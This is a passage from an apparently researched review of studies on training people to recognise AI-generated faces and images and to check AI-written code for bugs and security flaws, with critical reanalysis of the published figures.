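| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 | +14.1 | +22.7 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 | +7.6 | +15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 | +4.5 | +7.0 |

The study had no untrained group, and everyone assigned the same generator saw the same faces before the lesson and the same new faces after it. Some of the gains could therefore come from practice or an easier second test. The comparison between lessons is more reliable because both groups judged the same faces. The specific lesson was clearly better for single faces by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. For the three GANs, the differences in gains between the lessons were not statistically significant.

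The general lesson made people worse at recognising real faces in the tests with StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the score from 88% to 81%. Rehman and colleagues' results for diffusion faces follow the same pattern. When people already catch nearly all the AI faces, a list of faults found mostly in other generators' images mainly gives them new reasons to doubt real photographs. The specific lessons produced no significant loss on real faces.

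The specific lesson on StyleGAN3 raised accuracy on pairs by almost 23 points, compared with six to ten points in Gray and colleagues' experiment with the same generator. Guo and colleagues had found a previously unreported fault: small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that become clear when the image is enlarged. They also kept faces with glasses, which often had faults, while Gray and colleagues excluded them. A lesson's success evidently depends on whether its author has found a common fault that the test images still contain.

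Outside an experiment, though, people rarely know which generator might have made a face, so they can't choose the right specific lesson. Guo and colleagues tested each person only on the generator assigned to them, so we don't know how much a lesson on StyleGAN3, for instance, would help or harm someone looking at GPT-5's faces. The two generators produce different faults, which suggests that it would help little.

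People seem to remember the lessons. Five months later, 342 participants repeated the second test without further training. Their accuracy had changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 points, depending on the generator, the lesson and the type of question, and none of the declines was statistically significant. They had seen the faces in this test before, but they scored similarly on 20 new ones. Only the confidence of those who had taken a specific lesson fell significantly, from 3.67 to 3.41 out of 5.

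If people can remember faults for five months, a lesson is more likely to stop working because a new generator no longer makes those faults than because people have forgotten them. None of these experiments used a generator released in 2026. A new specific lesson would take learners only a few minutes, but somebody would first have to find the new faults. Guo and colleagues inspected 1,000 images to find the faults of their five generators.

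## Teaching people to judge AI-generated faces by overall impression

Teaching people to look for mismatched earrings stops working once a generator produces matching ones. Several psychologists have therefore taught people to judge the face as a whole, by qualities such as how well proportioned or memorable it is. Their courses are meant to correct the mistakes behind AI hyperrealism.

### Why some AI faces look more human than real ones

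In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White adults from the United States 50 real faces and 50 StyleGAN2 faces, all of White people. They used only AI faces without obvious faults, because fraudsters would also avoid faulty ones. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. They therefore detected 34% of the AI faces (the hit rate), mistook 49% of the real faces for AI (the false alarm rate), and were right about 43% of the time overall.

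Average sensitivity (d') was −0.49, clearly below zero, which means that participants saw a difference between AI and human faces but interpreted it backwards. They had little idea they were doing so. Those who mistook more AI faces for human ones were more confident in their answers about AI faces (a correlation of 0.39).

Miller and colleagues explain the effect with face-space theory, in which people mentally place each face by how far it differs from an average face at the centre. Ordinary faces cluster near the centre and look familiar and attractive, but are easy to confuse. Distinctive faces lie further out and are easier to remember. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so its faces should lie even closer to the centre than most real ones.

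To test this, Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the same faces without telling them that some were AI-generated. Each person rated the faces on one of 14 qualities. The researchers then compared the ratings with the first group's answers. The table shows the qualities that matter most for the later training.

| Quality | StyleGAN2 faces compared with real ones | How untrained people used it |
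|---|---|---|
| Well proportioned | More | Wrongly, as a sign of a human |
| Familiar | More | Wrongly, as a sign of a human |
| Memorable | Less | Wrongly, as a sign of AI |
| Attractive | More | Correctly, as a sign of AI |
| Symmetrical | More | Correctly, as a sign of AI |
| Distinctive | Less | Not at all |
| Expressive | Less | Not at all |
| High image quality | More | Not at all |
| Smooth skin | About the same | Wrongly, as a sign of AI |

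Facial proportions misled people the most. People did not use distinctiveness at all to judge the faces, so an average face seems to fool them because it looks familiar and well proportioned, not because they notice that it is average.

Hyperrealism also appeared in a University of Florida experiment described in *AI生成的脸为何比真人更“顺眼”？* (刘, 2026). The 126 participants, aged 18 to 89, rated AI faces as more real than photographs, and older people showed a stronger bias. But StyleGAN faces don't always produce this effect. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024), 20 participants correctly classified 79.5% of real and StyleGAN3 images.

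### Correcting a cue that people read backwards

Someone who gets 43% of answers right could get 57% right, a gain of 14 points, by giving the opposite answer every time, without noticing anything new. The Czech readers made a similar correction when they learned that smoother text usually came from the AI.

People could in principle gain much more than this. Miller and colleagues gave the ratings for all 14 qualities to a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 94% of the faces correctly, while the best human participant managed only 80%. However, the random forest used averages from about 22 people per quality, or roughly 300 ratings per face. A person looking at a profile photo has only their own impression, which is much less reliable. The 94% therefore shows how much information the faces contain, but most individuals probably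 couldn't reach it.

Super-recognisers may already use some of this information. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues found that AI faces were more average than real ones, and that 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15%. This fits Gray and colleagues' conclusion that super-recognisers' advantage does not come from spotting visible faults.

### Rating faces on six qualities

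*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports training 45 people to use their impressions of whole faces. One of the researchers explained the method to the Martlet, the student newspaper of the University of Victoria in Canada. Participants see faces labelled as human or AI and rate each one's distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The training takes about 30 minutes. Nobody tells participants how to use the six qualities, so they have to learn from the labels whether a high rating on each one suggests a human or an AI face.

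In Miller and colleagues' experiment, untrained people misread memorability and proportionality, ignored distinctiveness and expressiveness, and read symmetry and attractiveness correctly. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quotes Dawel as saying that people often take symmetry, proportion and attractiveness as signs of a human. The earlier experiment supports this only for proportion.

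All 45 participants did better after the training when tested on faces they had not seen during it. BBC News Brasil's *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026) reports that mean accuracy nearly doubled, from around 40% to 80%, with some people close to perfect. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after the training.

These are very large gains. Reversing every answer would have taken people from 40% to only 60%, so about half of the improvement must have come from something else, such as noticing qualities they had previously ignored. Greater suspicion alone could not have produced a score of 80% on a test with equal numbers of real and AI faces. If the test was split that way and people were no more inclined to answer "real" than "AI", d' rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Gray and colleagues' lesson on visible faults, which also used StyleGAN faces, raised typical participants'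 d' only from −0.49 to −0.07.

Dawel and colleagues also ran a test–retest control study, which ruled out practice on the test as the cause. It did not show which part of the training worked. Participants spent half an hour looking at labelled real and AI-generated faces, and might have learned as much without rating them. To test this, a comparison group could look at the same labelled faces for as long but rate something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

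The team in Victoria repeated the training online with new participants. In MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, the team's director, Jim Tanaka, says that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in under an hour and that people also became faster. If he meant percentage points, the gain was smaller than the 40 points calculated from the BBC's figures, but still much larger than most gains from lessons on visible faults. His colleague Eric Mah said the new participants improved "just as much" as the original ones.

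### Telling people which cues to trust

Researchers at the University of Southampton took a more explicit approach with DISCERN-AI, a three-part course that takes 15 to 20 minutes (University of Southampton, *Researchers help people detect AI faces*, 2026). The first part covers cues that people misread. It teaches that well-proportioned, familiar faces are more likely to be AI and memorable ones are more likely to be real. The second covers cues that people overlook, such as polished, high-quality images, which suggest AI, and distinctive faces, which suggest a real person. In the third, people learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which did not help to separate AI faces from real ones.

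In the University of Southampton's plan for the project, participants also practise in blocks, each of which concentrates on one feature and uses faces that show it clearly. Participants guess whether each face is real or AI-generated, then learn the answer. The plan mixes real and AI faces, following Kornell and Bjork's work on interleaving, and has the control group play Tetris.

*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people in total. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

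| Experiment | Design |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test, full course, second test |
| 2 | Full course or control task, then a test |
| 3A and 3B | Shortened course or control task, then a test at once and another after 20 days |

People were worse than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real ones before the course and after the control task, but better than chance after the course. Three of the experiments included a control group, so practice or an easier second test can't explain the improvement. Greater suspicion can't explain it either, because the course raised hit rates but lowered false alarm rates.

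The improvement was still there after 20 days, even though people had taken only the shortened course and did not expect the second test. Guo and colleagues' participants kept most of what they learned about visible faults for five months, so neither kind of lesson seems to fade quickly. But the DISCERN-AI tests used only StyleGAN2 faces, so they can't show whether the cues will work on another generator's faces.

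The university's announcement says that computer models using the same cues reached 94%, outperforming the trainees. According to its project plan, that figure came from Miller and colleagues' program, which had the advantage of using averaged ratings.

### Whether these cues will outlast artefacts

Dawel and colleagues argue that global cues may be "a more durable defense" than artefacts alone. A developer can fix badly drawn teeth without changing how the generator works, but any system that learns from millions of photographs will tend to reproduce what those photographs have in common. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* makes the same argument and describes AI faces as a little too balanced and too conventional.

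Some evidence from newer generators supports this. Guo and colleagues found that over half of the faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 had an idealised look, which is similar to the attractiveness cue. But untrained people already recognised most of those faces as AI-generated, so training would improve their accuracy less.

Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, found a case where a lesson might help more. The real faces were poor-quality webcam photographs, and the AI faces were ChatGPT-4o's imitations of that style. Most people could tell the two kinds apart but took the AI faces for real ones. They made this mistake more often when the faces on each trial matched in race and gender, which made the AI faces' greater polish stand out. DISCERN-AI's rule that polished images are more likely to be AI should correct this mistake, but nobody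 has tried the course on these faces. Gauthier also concludes that averageness does not fully explain hyperrealism, because the same faces fooled people more when race and gender matched.

The clearest evidence against the durability argument comes from faces made with the diffusion model Adobe Firefly. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 young adults saw 20 of these faces and 20 real ones, from four ethnic groups, for 2.75 seconds each. After only a few labelled examples and practice items, they were right 65.5% of the time, with a d' of 0.85. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be human, so there was no hyperrealism for training to correct.

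Participants also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas Miller and colleagues found the opposite for StyleGAN2. People who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate, though DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore it. Someone who took that course and applied its rules to these faces might therefore do worse than someone untrained. The evidence for a reversal is not strong, because the difference in distinctiveness is small and participants rated each face just after deciding whether it was real, which may have influenced the rating.

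Firefly may not be an exception among diffusion models. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* reports that diffusion faces look less photorealistic than GAN faces, although people trust them more. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) measured averageness from the shapes of real, GAN and diffusion faces and found that it did not reliably predict how real the faces seemed to people. This weakens the claim that average faces look real because they are average. The training does not depend on that claim, only on AI faces differing from real ones in a consistent direction, regardless of how untrained people interpret the difference.

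Memorability may hold up better than distinctiveness. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, used AI faces from Generated Photos, a website where users can customise a face. Their 54 participants later recognised 72.9% of the AI faces they had seen and 66.6% of the real ones, which seems to contradict the idea that AI faces are less memorable. But each question asked which of two faces the person had seen before, and the answers depended on the pairing:

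| Faces shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two real faces | 74.8% |
| Two AI faces | 65.5% |
| One of each, AI face seen before | 79.8% |
| One of each, real face seen before | 58.2% |

When a pair had one AI face and one real face, people picked the AI face as the one they had seen before about 61% of the time, although they had seen it in only half of these pairs. When both faces were of the same kind, so this tendency could not help, they remembered the real ones better. The AI faces apparently felt familiar without being memorable, as one would expect from Miller and colleagues' ratings.

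The evidence on non-White faces is thinner, and the ratings behind both courses came from White faces only. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data, they found hyperrealism only for White faces. People judged 69.5% of the White AI faces human, compared with 52.2% of the White real ones. For non-White faces, the figures were 50.5% for AI faces and 51.3% for real ones. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because about 69% of the faces StyleGAN2 learned from were White. People saw no difference between AI and real non-White faces, rather than misreading them, so a course would have to teach them a new distinction. With ChatGPT-4o, Gauthier found that hyperrealism was not limited to White faces, so this pattern too may depend on the generator.

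A fraudster could defeat the method with a deliberately distinctive face, even if generators still typically produce average ones. They need only one picture, so they could ask for a crooked nose and an uneven smile, or generate a thousand faces and keep the oddest. Dawel points out that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Once the new cues are widely known, they can avoid bland faces just as easily. No published study appears to have tested either course on faces chosen this way.

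Fraudsters can also start from a photograph of a real person. In *Diffusion Facial Forgery Detection* (2024), 70 people judged 200 images each, half of them fake. Fakes made by altering a single real image were the hardest to recognise, because they kept much of the original lighting and texture. They may also keep the real person's asymmetry and expression, leaving little for someone trained to judge by overall impression to notice.

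Dawel has said the team still has to find out whether the training works on AI faces from other generators, and that it is working on making the benefits last. James Dunn, another of the researchers, told the Martlet that the next step was to test newer and different systems. McGuire and colleagues plan to compare the qualities people associate with GAN and diffusion faces, which would show which cues the two kinds share.

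Dawel also worked on the 2023 hyperrealism study, in which Miller and colleagues warned that training people on particular qualities could make them more overconfident as technology improved and some of those qualities became outdated. They suggested that it might be more helpful to teach people how realistic AI faces can look and how limited their own judgement is.

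## Training analysts and the public on varied images

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for safety inspections, which delayed 32 services. A lesson about faces would not have helped anyone recognise the image as AI-generated. Generators have more chances to make mistakes in pictures of crowds, objects and buildings, but real photographs of such scenes also contain more oddities that people can take for mistakes.

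### Which images are hardest

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. Most judgements were of 149 real photographs and 450 images of people made with the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, which is a d' of about 1.35. The table gives the averages by type of scene, excluding images that more than 90% of visitors got right.

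| Scene | AI images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 73% | 71% |
| One person, full body | 77% | 76% |
| Posed group | 76% | 77% |
| Candid group | 73% | 75% |

Portraits were the hardest to judge because they usually show one person in a simple pose against a blurred background, which leaves little room for visible errors, and because photographers often retouch real ones. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to judge, but AI-generated images of candid groups, the most complex scenes, were nearly as hard as portraits. Images without people may be even harder. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) describes a quiz in which over 12,500 participants correctly judged 65% of the images of faces and 59% of the landscapes.

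Visitors also seemed to pay too much attention to anatomy and too little to objects. When they explained why an image looked AI-generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned objects that could not work or made no sense. But in the 218 AI images that visitors found hardest, faults in objects were slightly more common than faults in anatomy (59% of images versus 51%). A course could therefore help by teaching people to look less at hands and more at the rest of the picture.

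The choice of images also matters. The researchers had picked their 450 images from more than 3,000 attempts. They reused the prompts for 39 of the 450 and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones.

Detection also depends on the generator. Högemann and colleagues showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 real photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants caught only 29% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, the highest-ranked of the five generators, compared with an average of about 72% for the other four. Each generator contributed only five images, so a few unusually convincing ones could account for some of that gap. Participants often described the newer images as "too perfect" but couldn't point to a fault.

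### A 30-minute lesson for intelligence analysts

Some of the same researchers then trained 32 intelligence analysts employed by the US government, using real and AI images from the website. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes the lesson, which an expert gave remotely with 32 slides showing 50 AI images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of fault:

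- anatomical faults, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck
- stylistic faults, such as waxy skin or a scene lit like a film
- functional faults, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
- violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions
- sociocultural faults, such as soldiers in the wrong uniform

The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it, with no time limit per image. Some analysts began with set A and the others with set B, to counterbalance the design. The two sets had the same mix of scenes, and most AI images had a real counterpart with a similar subject and pose.

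The published result is a gain of 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) from a starting accuracy of 72%. In the same analysis, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on real photographs (0.7 to 27.7) and by 4 points on AI images (−5.8 to 13.8), and the rise on AI images was not statistically significant. These figures do not measure the effect of the lesson. If they did, the lesson would be very unusual, since most lessons on faults in faces made people reject more real photographs.

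The published regression coefficients give the average score for each set before and after the lesson:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, set A | 72% | 78% | +6 |
| All images, set B | 68% | 73% | +5 |
| Real images, set A | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Real images, set B | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| AI images, set A | 78% | 87% | +9 |
| AI images, set B | 77% | 84% | +7 |

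Analysts who began with set B improved by 10 points, from 68% to 78%. Those who began with set A improved by 1 point, from 72% to 73%. The effect of the training is the average of the two gains, about 5.5 points, but the researchers reported the difference between them, 9 points.

The difference comes from the unequal difficulty of the two sets, not from what people learned. If set A is D points easier than set B, analysts who finish with set A gain 2D points more than those who finish with set B, no matter how much the lesson helps. The 9-point difference therefore means set A was about 4.5 points easier. The 14.2-point difference for real photographs has the same cause.

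The lesson does seem to have worked, though less dramatically and in a different way. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI images and 3 points on real ones. In the researchers' separate signal detection analysis, which avoids the problem by averaging over the two orders, d' rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) and c moved by −0.12, a small and non-significant shift towards answering "AI". The rates in the table imply almost the same changes. The analysts became better at telling the images apart, mostly by recognising more of the AI images.

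### Why the analysts did not reject more real photographs

Although most of the images in the lesson were AI-generated, the analysts' false alarm rate fell slightly, from about 36% to 33%. The seven real images may have helped by showing that an odd detail does not prove an image is fake, since they had faults unrelated to AI, such as compression marks and uneven focus. The expert also warned the analysts not to rely on a single cue, and taught them to look for things that generators usually can't produce, which, unlike a list of faults, gives them a way to find evidence that an image is real.

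Familiarity with the test is another possible reason. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website called 63% of the images fake at the start, but this tendency shrank after only a few images. The analysts' tendency to call images fake might have shrunk in the same way without a lesson, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

However, practice probably explains little of the rise in d'. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) found no improvement over 20 images without feedback, with people right about 63% of the first five and 64% of the last five. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports average accuracy of 54% on difficult Midjourney images, with limited improvement when people repeated the quiz.

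### Experience, scenes and repeated images

Analysts with no digital forensics experience improved by 9.2 points, those with less than a year's experience by 5.4, and those with more than a year's by 2.0. These are ordinary before-and-after changes, and they again average about 5.5. The least experienced analysts had the most room to improve because they started at 63%, while the others started at about 74%.

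Familiarity with generative AI showed the opposite pattern. Frequent users gained 7.2 points, occasional users 6.0 and rare users 2.9. Each group had only about ten people and the confidence intervals overlap, so neither pattern is reliable. The order of the sets could also distort results in such small groups, because anyone who finished with the easier set A had an advantage of about 4.5 points.

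Something is clearly wrong with the published estimates, because they include a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, where analysts started at 69.3%. A gain that large would take them past 100%. The figure comes from the same calculation as the 9 points and mainly reflects the much easier portraits in set A.

Comparing the results image by image is more useful. Accuracy was higher after the lesson on 65 of the 97 images and lower on 32, with the largest gains mostly on portraits. Each image received only about 13 answers before the lesson and 13 after it, so the result for any single image is uncertain. A plausible explanation for the gains on portraits is that analysts relied less on anatomy. Before the lesson, 58% of their comments mentioned it, often hands and fingers, which a close-up seldom shows. Afterwards, 44% did, while comments on style rose from 13% to 20% and those on functional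 faults from 30% to 39%. After the lesson, one analyst noticed "uniformity of dirt", and another saw compression marks in someone's clothes but not in their hair.

Five of the test images had also appeared in the lesson. The researchers repeated their analysis without them and got an even larger figure, 11.3 points, but like the original figure, it also reflects the difficulty of the sets. A simple calculation better suggests that the repeated images had little effect, since they account for only about 5% of the answers. If analysts would normally have got 70% of them right and the lesson raised that to 100%, overall accuracy would have risen by only 1.5 points.

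The lesson and the test both used the same three families of generator, in versions from 2024 or earlier. The results show that people can apply such a lesson to new and varied images from familiar generators, but not how well they would do with an unfamiliar one. The study also had no delayed test.

### Five short lessons for the public

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, did include an untrained group. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five lessons or to none, and kept 1,112 after removing those who answered carelessly. One lesson gave written tips on the five kinds of fault that the analysts studied. Another illustrated each tip with an AI image, and a third turned those images into a game in which people clicked on the fault. A fourth gave people feedback on ten practice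 images, and the last briefly explained how image generators work.

Everyone then judged ten AI images and five real ones, which ranged from everyday scenes to possible political disinformation. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 561 new people, this time preregistering it. The table gives each group's average hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F), and the d' calculated from those averages.

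| Lesson | First: H | First: F | First: d' | Repeat: H | Repeat: F | Repeat: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 68% | 17% | 1.45 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 80% | 22% | 1.60 |
| Illustrated tips | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 81% | 17% | 1.84 |
| Game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 78% | 25% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 69% | 15% | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 72% | 20% | 1.43 |

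The illustrated tips did best in both experiments. In the first, they raised the hit rate from 61% to 74%, but false alarms also rose, from 16% to 20%. If people had only become more suspicious, the same rise in false alarms would have come with a hit rate of about 67%, so roughly half of the 13-point gain came from better discrimination. In the repeat, false alarms hardly changed, and almost all of the gain came from better discrimination.

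In the repeat, the game raised the hit rate on AI images by a statistically significant 9 points, but this gain is misleading because false alarms rose by nearly as much and d' did not improve.

The evidence doesn't support Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that their lessons left people no more sceptical of real images. They had decided in advance that a lesson would count as harmless if its effect on real images was reliably smaller than 5 points in either direction, and none of the lessons passed. In the first experiment, the illustrated tips could have made people anywhere from 1 point better to 9 points worse at recognising real photographs, so the result doesn't rule out harm.

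Two weeks later, participants judged a new set of images. In the first experiment, people who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68% of the AI images and the untrained group caught 64%, a difference that was not significant. In the repeat, the figures were 78% and 69%, a significant difference. The trained group's lead in d' had shrunk to 0.08 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the repeat, less than half its size right after the lesson. Guo and colleagues' participants kept more of what they had learned about faces for five months, perhaps because their lesson was longer and included practice questions.

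Ten practice images with feedback had no clear effect. Ten may be too few. The AI images among them were also chosen to illustrate obvious faults, and people who already recognise an image as fake learn little from hearing that they were right.

### Feedback on edited photographs

Feedback helped much more in a preregistered experiment with photographs that people had edited. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, showed 268 people 16 unaltered and 16 altered images from an online forum for image editing. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each answer was right, and a third also got a short lesson on the type of edit when they made a mistake. The groups averaged 18.0, 22.1 and 22.3 out of 32.

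| Share judged correctly | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something erased and the gap filled | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| Part of the image copied elsewhere in it | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Parts of several images combined | 62% | 75% | 78% |
| Retouched | 65% | 67% | 74% |
| Unaltered | 57% | 70% | 69% |

The last row, calculated from the others and the total scores, shows that people improved as much on unaltered images as on altered ones, so they did not simply become more suspicious. Sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.0. Feedback improved detection of erased objects the most, but they remained the hardest to notice, presumably because the edit removes what would give it away. Adding the lesson to the feedback produced no measurable further improvement.

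People may have improved because they took more care, not because they learned new cues. The groups with feedback were already about 13 points ahead on the first four images, as large a lead as they had over all 32. The estimate for four images is imprecise, but people can't learn much about four types of edit from feedback on at most three earlier answers. Knowing that their answers would be marked might have been enough to make them look carefully. Hoq and colleagues gave the feedback during the test and did not test people afterwards without it, so the gain might disappear when the marking stops.

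They also found, as Tan and colleagues did, that people were less accurate when they took longer. This is probably because people spend more time on harder images. When Kamali and colleagues varied the viewing time at random, accuracy on AI images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds.

### Newer image generators

No published training experiment appears to have used an image generator released in 2026. The most recent evidence on untrained people comes from Tan and colleagues, who tested generators current in late 2025. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six generators made new images from the descriptions. The 136 participants had no forensic training, knew that some images might be fake, and could not zoom in.

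| Generator | Images recognised as AI | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 0.33 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 |

All six generators were compared with the same set of real photographs, so d' is calculated with the same false alarm rate for each: participants called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. They called 48.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's images fake, so they had a weak ability to tell the two apart. Tan and colleagues nevertheless describe detection of the two hardest generators as no better than chance, because people caught about half of the images.

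It is still far below the d' of about 1.35 for the 2024 images on Kamali and colleagues' website, even though Kamali's team had picked convincing images and Tan and colleagues used whatever the generators produced. The subjects and viewing conditions also differed, so newer technology may not explain the whole drop. Recent generators also don't always produce convincing images, as the results for Qwen and Hunyuan show.

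False alarms may be the more serious problem with this material. People rejected 51% of the real receipts, and caught 71% of the fake ones largely because they distrusted receipts in general. With damaged electronics, they rejected only 31% of the real photographs but missed 43% of the fakes. Teaching claims staff only what fake receipts look like would not help customers who have genuine ones.

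## Training programmers to judge generated code

Programmers can often check their judgement of generated code by running it, but people looking at a photograph have no such test. A reviewer has to decide whether the code does what it should and whether an attacker could misuse it, not whether an AI wrote it. Several research groups have built courses or exercises to teach this skill since 2023, but most recorded learners' opinions or behaviour, not whether the learners got better at finding faults.

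### A fault that an obvious test misses

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function in the language C that finds the last zero in a list of numbers, and gets this:

```c
int last_zero(int a[], int size) {
    for (int i = size - 1; i > 0; i--) {
        if (a[i] == 0) return i;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

Here `a` is the list and `size` is its length. C numbers positions from 0, so the last position is `size - 1`. The loop starts there, moves backwards and returns the position of the first zero it finds. For the list 5, 0, 3, 0, 7, the function correctly returns 3, so a hurried reviewer might approve it.

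A trained reviewer first states what the code should do, for example, "return the position of the last zero, or −1 if the list has none." The reviewer then chooses inputs at the limits of that specification.

| List | Correct answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 3, 0, 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 7 | −1 | −1 |
| empty | −1 | −1 |
| 0, 4, 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

To find the cause, the reviewer traces the list 0, 4, 7 through the loop. The variable `i` starts at 2, where the number is 7, and then becomes 1, where it is 4. It then becomes 0, but the loop runs only while `i` is greater than 0, so it stops without looking at the first number. The reviewer records the failure as a test:

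```c
assert(last_zero((int[]){0, 4, 7}, 3) == 0);
```

The test fails now and will pass once someone changes `>` to `>=`. It will also catch the same mistake if another model rewrites the function later.

Random inputs would be a poor substitute for these boundary cases. If a list of ten numbers has one zero in a random position, the fault appears only when the zero comes first, which happens one time in ten. Five such tests would all pass about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

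The task comes from an experiment with programming students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), but the fault above is invented. One of the faults the students saw was a loop that started at `size`, one position past the end of the list. C does not prevent this, so the function checks whatever is in memory there, and a test can pass by luck. A more reliable test stores the numbers 5, 0, 3, 0 but tells the function to search only the first three. The right answer is 1, but the faulty version checks the fourth number and returns 3.

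### Code that works but is not safe

Ordinary tests check whether a program does what users want, so they can miss ways an attacker could misuse it. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026) shows a function that ChatGPT wrote for uploading files to a website. It stores files correctly, but an attacker could use it to overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. In BaxBench, a test of AI-written server programs cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), about half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack.

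Tracing the data also helps programmers judge generated code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a coding session in which one participant noticed that a generated function for updating profiles took the user's ID from the incoming request instead of from the server's record of who had logged in. Anyone could therefore change the ID in a request and edit another person's profile. A suitable test would log in as one user, send a request with another user's ID, and check that the server rejects it.

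Only one other participant in the 14 sessions found a security problem that the task had not mentioned, by asking the AI whether there were any more. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that was still vulnerable.

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, offers an explanation. Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. Someone who approves an AI's change after it has passed the automatic tests doesn't face that check, and can wrongly believe they understand the code. Spinellis argues this rather than testing it by experiment, but the explanation fits what happened in the sessions.

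### Practice in explaining bugs

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest measured gain. In its system, HypoCompass, learners act as teaching assistants to simulated students, whose faulty programs GPT-3.5 wrote. A learner writes a set of test inputs, picks one that makes a program fail, and chooses an explanation of the bug from a list in which the wrong options describe similar bugs. If the learner chooses correctly, the model repairs the code. Otherwise, it points out how the chosen explanation differs from what the code does. Learners write no code, so they can concentrate on one skill and get immediate feedback, as in deliberate practice.

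Nineteen novices took a test, practised on six faulty programs and took a second test, all in about an hour.

| | Change in score | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test inputs | +6.1% | −23.6% |
| Explaining bugs | +15.8% | −9.0% |
| Whole test | +11.7% | −13.6% |

The overall changes in score and time were both statistically significant (p = 0.033 and p = 0.003). The learners' confidence in their debugging also rose by 15%, but that alone would not show that they had learned anything.

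The two tests used different problems in counterbalanced order, so an easier second test can't explain the gain. But the study had no control group, and learners may have improved partly because they had seen the question format before. Ma and colleagues named a controlled comparison as future work. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) mistakenly describes the result as a 12% improvement "compared to controls".

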